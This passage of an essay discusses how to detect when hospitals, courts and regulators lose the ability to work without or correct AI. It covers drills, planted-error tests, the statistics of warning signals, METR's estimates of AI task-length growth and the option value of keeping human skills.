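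Outsiders may not be able to check the figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, but without that evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Companies could publish the results of planted-error tests without revealing much about how they build their models.

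### Whether voters, courts and regulators still change outcomes

Elections test whether voters can change a government's policies, but they happen only every few years. Court and regulatory records provide more frequent evidence. The useful measure is whether agencies and companies comply with rulings, for example by restoring a benefit or withdrawing a product by the deadline.

The number of appeals against AI decisions is a poor warning sign. It may fall because decisions have improved, or because people can no longer work out what to challenge. Sahoo argues that ways of contesting AI decisions depend on human expertise and standing, so they would work worst when people most needed them. Similarly, regulators might block fewer products because the products have become safer or because the companies have become too powerful.

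Re-examining a random sample of cases would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose an independent panel reviews 200 refused benefit claims without using AI and finds that 20 refusals were wrong. If ordinary appeals reversed only two of those 20, the appeal system is correcting a tenth of the mistakes. A strike or a change in the law could temporarily lower that share, so a low share in one quarter would not prove that the courts had lost power.

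A test this small could not show whether a government would leave office after losing an election. It might reveal weaker courts beforehand, but all of these measures could look normal until the day of a sudden seizure of power.

### An afternoon of tests or ten years of records

Passive statistics need far more time. If a record of n values has an autocorrelation of a, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical error, is roughly

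√((1 − a²)/n).

With an autocorrelation of 0.6, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.25 for ten yearly values and 0.13 for 36 monthly ones. The ten yearly values would give a 95% margin of about ±0.5, too wide to distinguish a society that recovers quickly from one that hardly recovers.

Collecting data monthly instead of yearly helps only if the thing being measured changes within months. A yearly autocorrelation of 0.6 corresponds to a monthly one of about 0.96. After 36 months, the margin of error would still include yearly values from about 0.2 to 1, because three years is too short to observe many recoveries from disturbances that last for years, however often we measure.

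Now suppose ten doctors each read 20 old scans without AI in an afternoon, and their accuracy has fallen to 80%, from 90% at an earlier drill of the same size. The standard error of the change is about 3.5 percentage points, so the hospital has about an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because one poor reader can make many of the mistakes.

Drills are more informative than ordinary records because the hospital chooses the disturbance and knows its size. It can repeat the same test and see whether its restart time grows, for example from two hours to three and then to five. In ordinary records, a bad year might mean either slower recovery or a larger shock. This ambiguity is one of the ways the statistics fail in ecosystems.

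A small drill can't locate a threshold. A hospital may handle a one-day outage well and still fail after a month, when its temporary staff are exhausted. Someone could extend the drill to a week, but a long enough drill would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

If real problems are rare, most alarms from even a fairly good signal will be false. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 hospitals, and 50 of them (5%) are losing the ability to work without AI. A signal that catches 70% of real cases flags 35 of these hospitals. If it also wrongly flags 30% of the other 950, it produces 285 false alarms. Only 35 of the 320 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

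Such an alarm could justify a drill, but not banning AI from a hospital. Suppose the drill detects 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the alarm's. About 60 alarms would remain, and about half would be right. The regulator would have to run 320 drills and would still miss 18 or 19 of the 50 hospitals in trouble.

The response to each alarm can therefore start with a cheap check and become stronger if the check confirms the problem:

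| Alarm | Check first | If the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do worse without AI | Repeat the drill with other staff and cases | Restore training and stop cutting experienced staff |
| Errors take longer to find | Plant test errors | Check more output, and limit the AI to actions people can undo |
| Changing supplier costs more | Move a small part of the work | Shorten contracts and keep a second supplier |
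| People accept more wrong advice | Test again with a lighter workload | Have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's |
| Appeals correct fewer mistakes | Re-examine a random sample | Suspend automated decisions in that area and fund legal help |

Organisations should agree on how they will respond to an alarm before it goes off, because once a drill has gone badly, the manager who has to pay for retraining has a reason to blame the test.

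### Comparing the delays with the pace of AI

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and AI counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The table shows how much the task length would grow during several delays.

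| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 81 days until police learned of the false tip | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Three months between drills | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Seven months until Anthropic found the January incident | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| One year between ratings of democracy | 10 times | 7 times |
| Three years of monthly records | 1,000 times | 330 times |

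The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The task lengths are less certain, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal proportional increases in task length can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

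Real work has also changed more slowly than test results have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside AI companies, using tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI even more slowly than AI companies.

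When AI becomes able to do tasks ten times as long, people do not lose their skills ten times as fast. The danger is that a monitoring scheme will test the wrong work. A drill that a hospital designs in January may cover only scans, and by June the hospital may also use AI to plan treatment. Its managers should choose the content of each drill from a current list of what the AI does.

The amount of warning depends on how quickly people lose the skill. Suppose a hospital's unaided accuracy starts at 90% and becomes unsafe at 70%. Quarterly drills reveal the problem once accuracy has fallen by 10 points, and retraining takes a year. If accuracy falls by 5 points a year, it reaches 70% after four years. The drills detect the fall within two years and three months, so retraining finishes with at least nine months to spare. If accuracy falls by 10 points a year, retraining could finish up to three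 months too late. More frequent drills could bring detection forward by at most three months, so the hospital would gain more from faster retraining or from larger drills that detect a smaller fall.

### Precaution without a forecast

Some precautions make sense even if nobody can predict when a society will reach a threshold. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that an irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. The benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more is called option value.

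Suppose a health service could close the programme that trains doctors to read scans without AI. This would save $10 million over the next five years and another $10 million over the five years after that. But there is an 8% chance that the AI will prove unsafe in the second period, and having no trained doctors would then cost $200 million. The expected result of closing the programme now is

10 + 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 200 = $3.2 million.

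This is better than keeping the programme forever, which saves nothing. But the health service could also wait five years and close the programme only if the AI has proved safe. It would give up the first $10 million, and its expected saving would be 0.92 × 10, or $9.2 million. Waiting is therefore worth $6 million more than closing now.

That result depends on the health service learning, before the second decision, whether the AI is safe. If it learned nothing in five years, closing the programme at that point would risk more than it saved, so the service would have to keep it and would have done better to close it at the start. Drills and planted errors are valuable partly because they provide the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

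The argument doesn't require a date for a collapse, but it requires a rough estimate of how likely and how large the loss is. If closing the programme saved over $16 million in the first five years, the health service should close it at once. Thomä and Caldecott say the stakes are too high to "wait and see" whether society is crossing its boundaries. Without probabilities or thresholds, though, that reasoning could justify restricting almost any use of AI.

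Caution also does irreversible harm. If a hospital delays a tool that finds more cancers, some patients will die before it is adopted. The Oxford group includes forgone benefits and AI investments that lose their value among the harms of using too little AI. Keeping doctors trained while they use the tool does less harm than keeping it out of the hospital, because patients benefit from the AI in the meantime.

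A reserve of this kind looks wasteful every year that the AI works, so its budget is easy to cut. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention work that only a supermajority could change. That would protect training and drills in a crisis, but it would also make them hard to end if they proved useless. A ten-year budget that then needs a new vote would avoid this, provided the people voting had seen the drill results.
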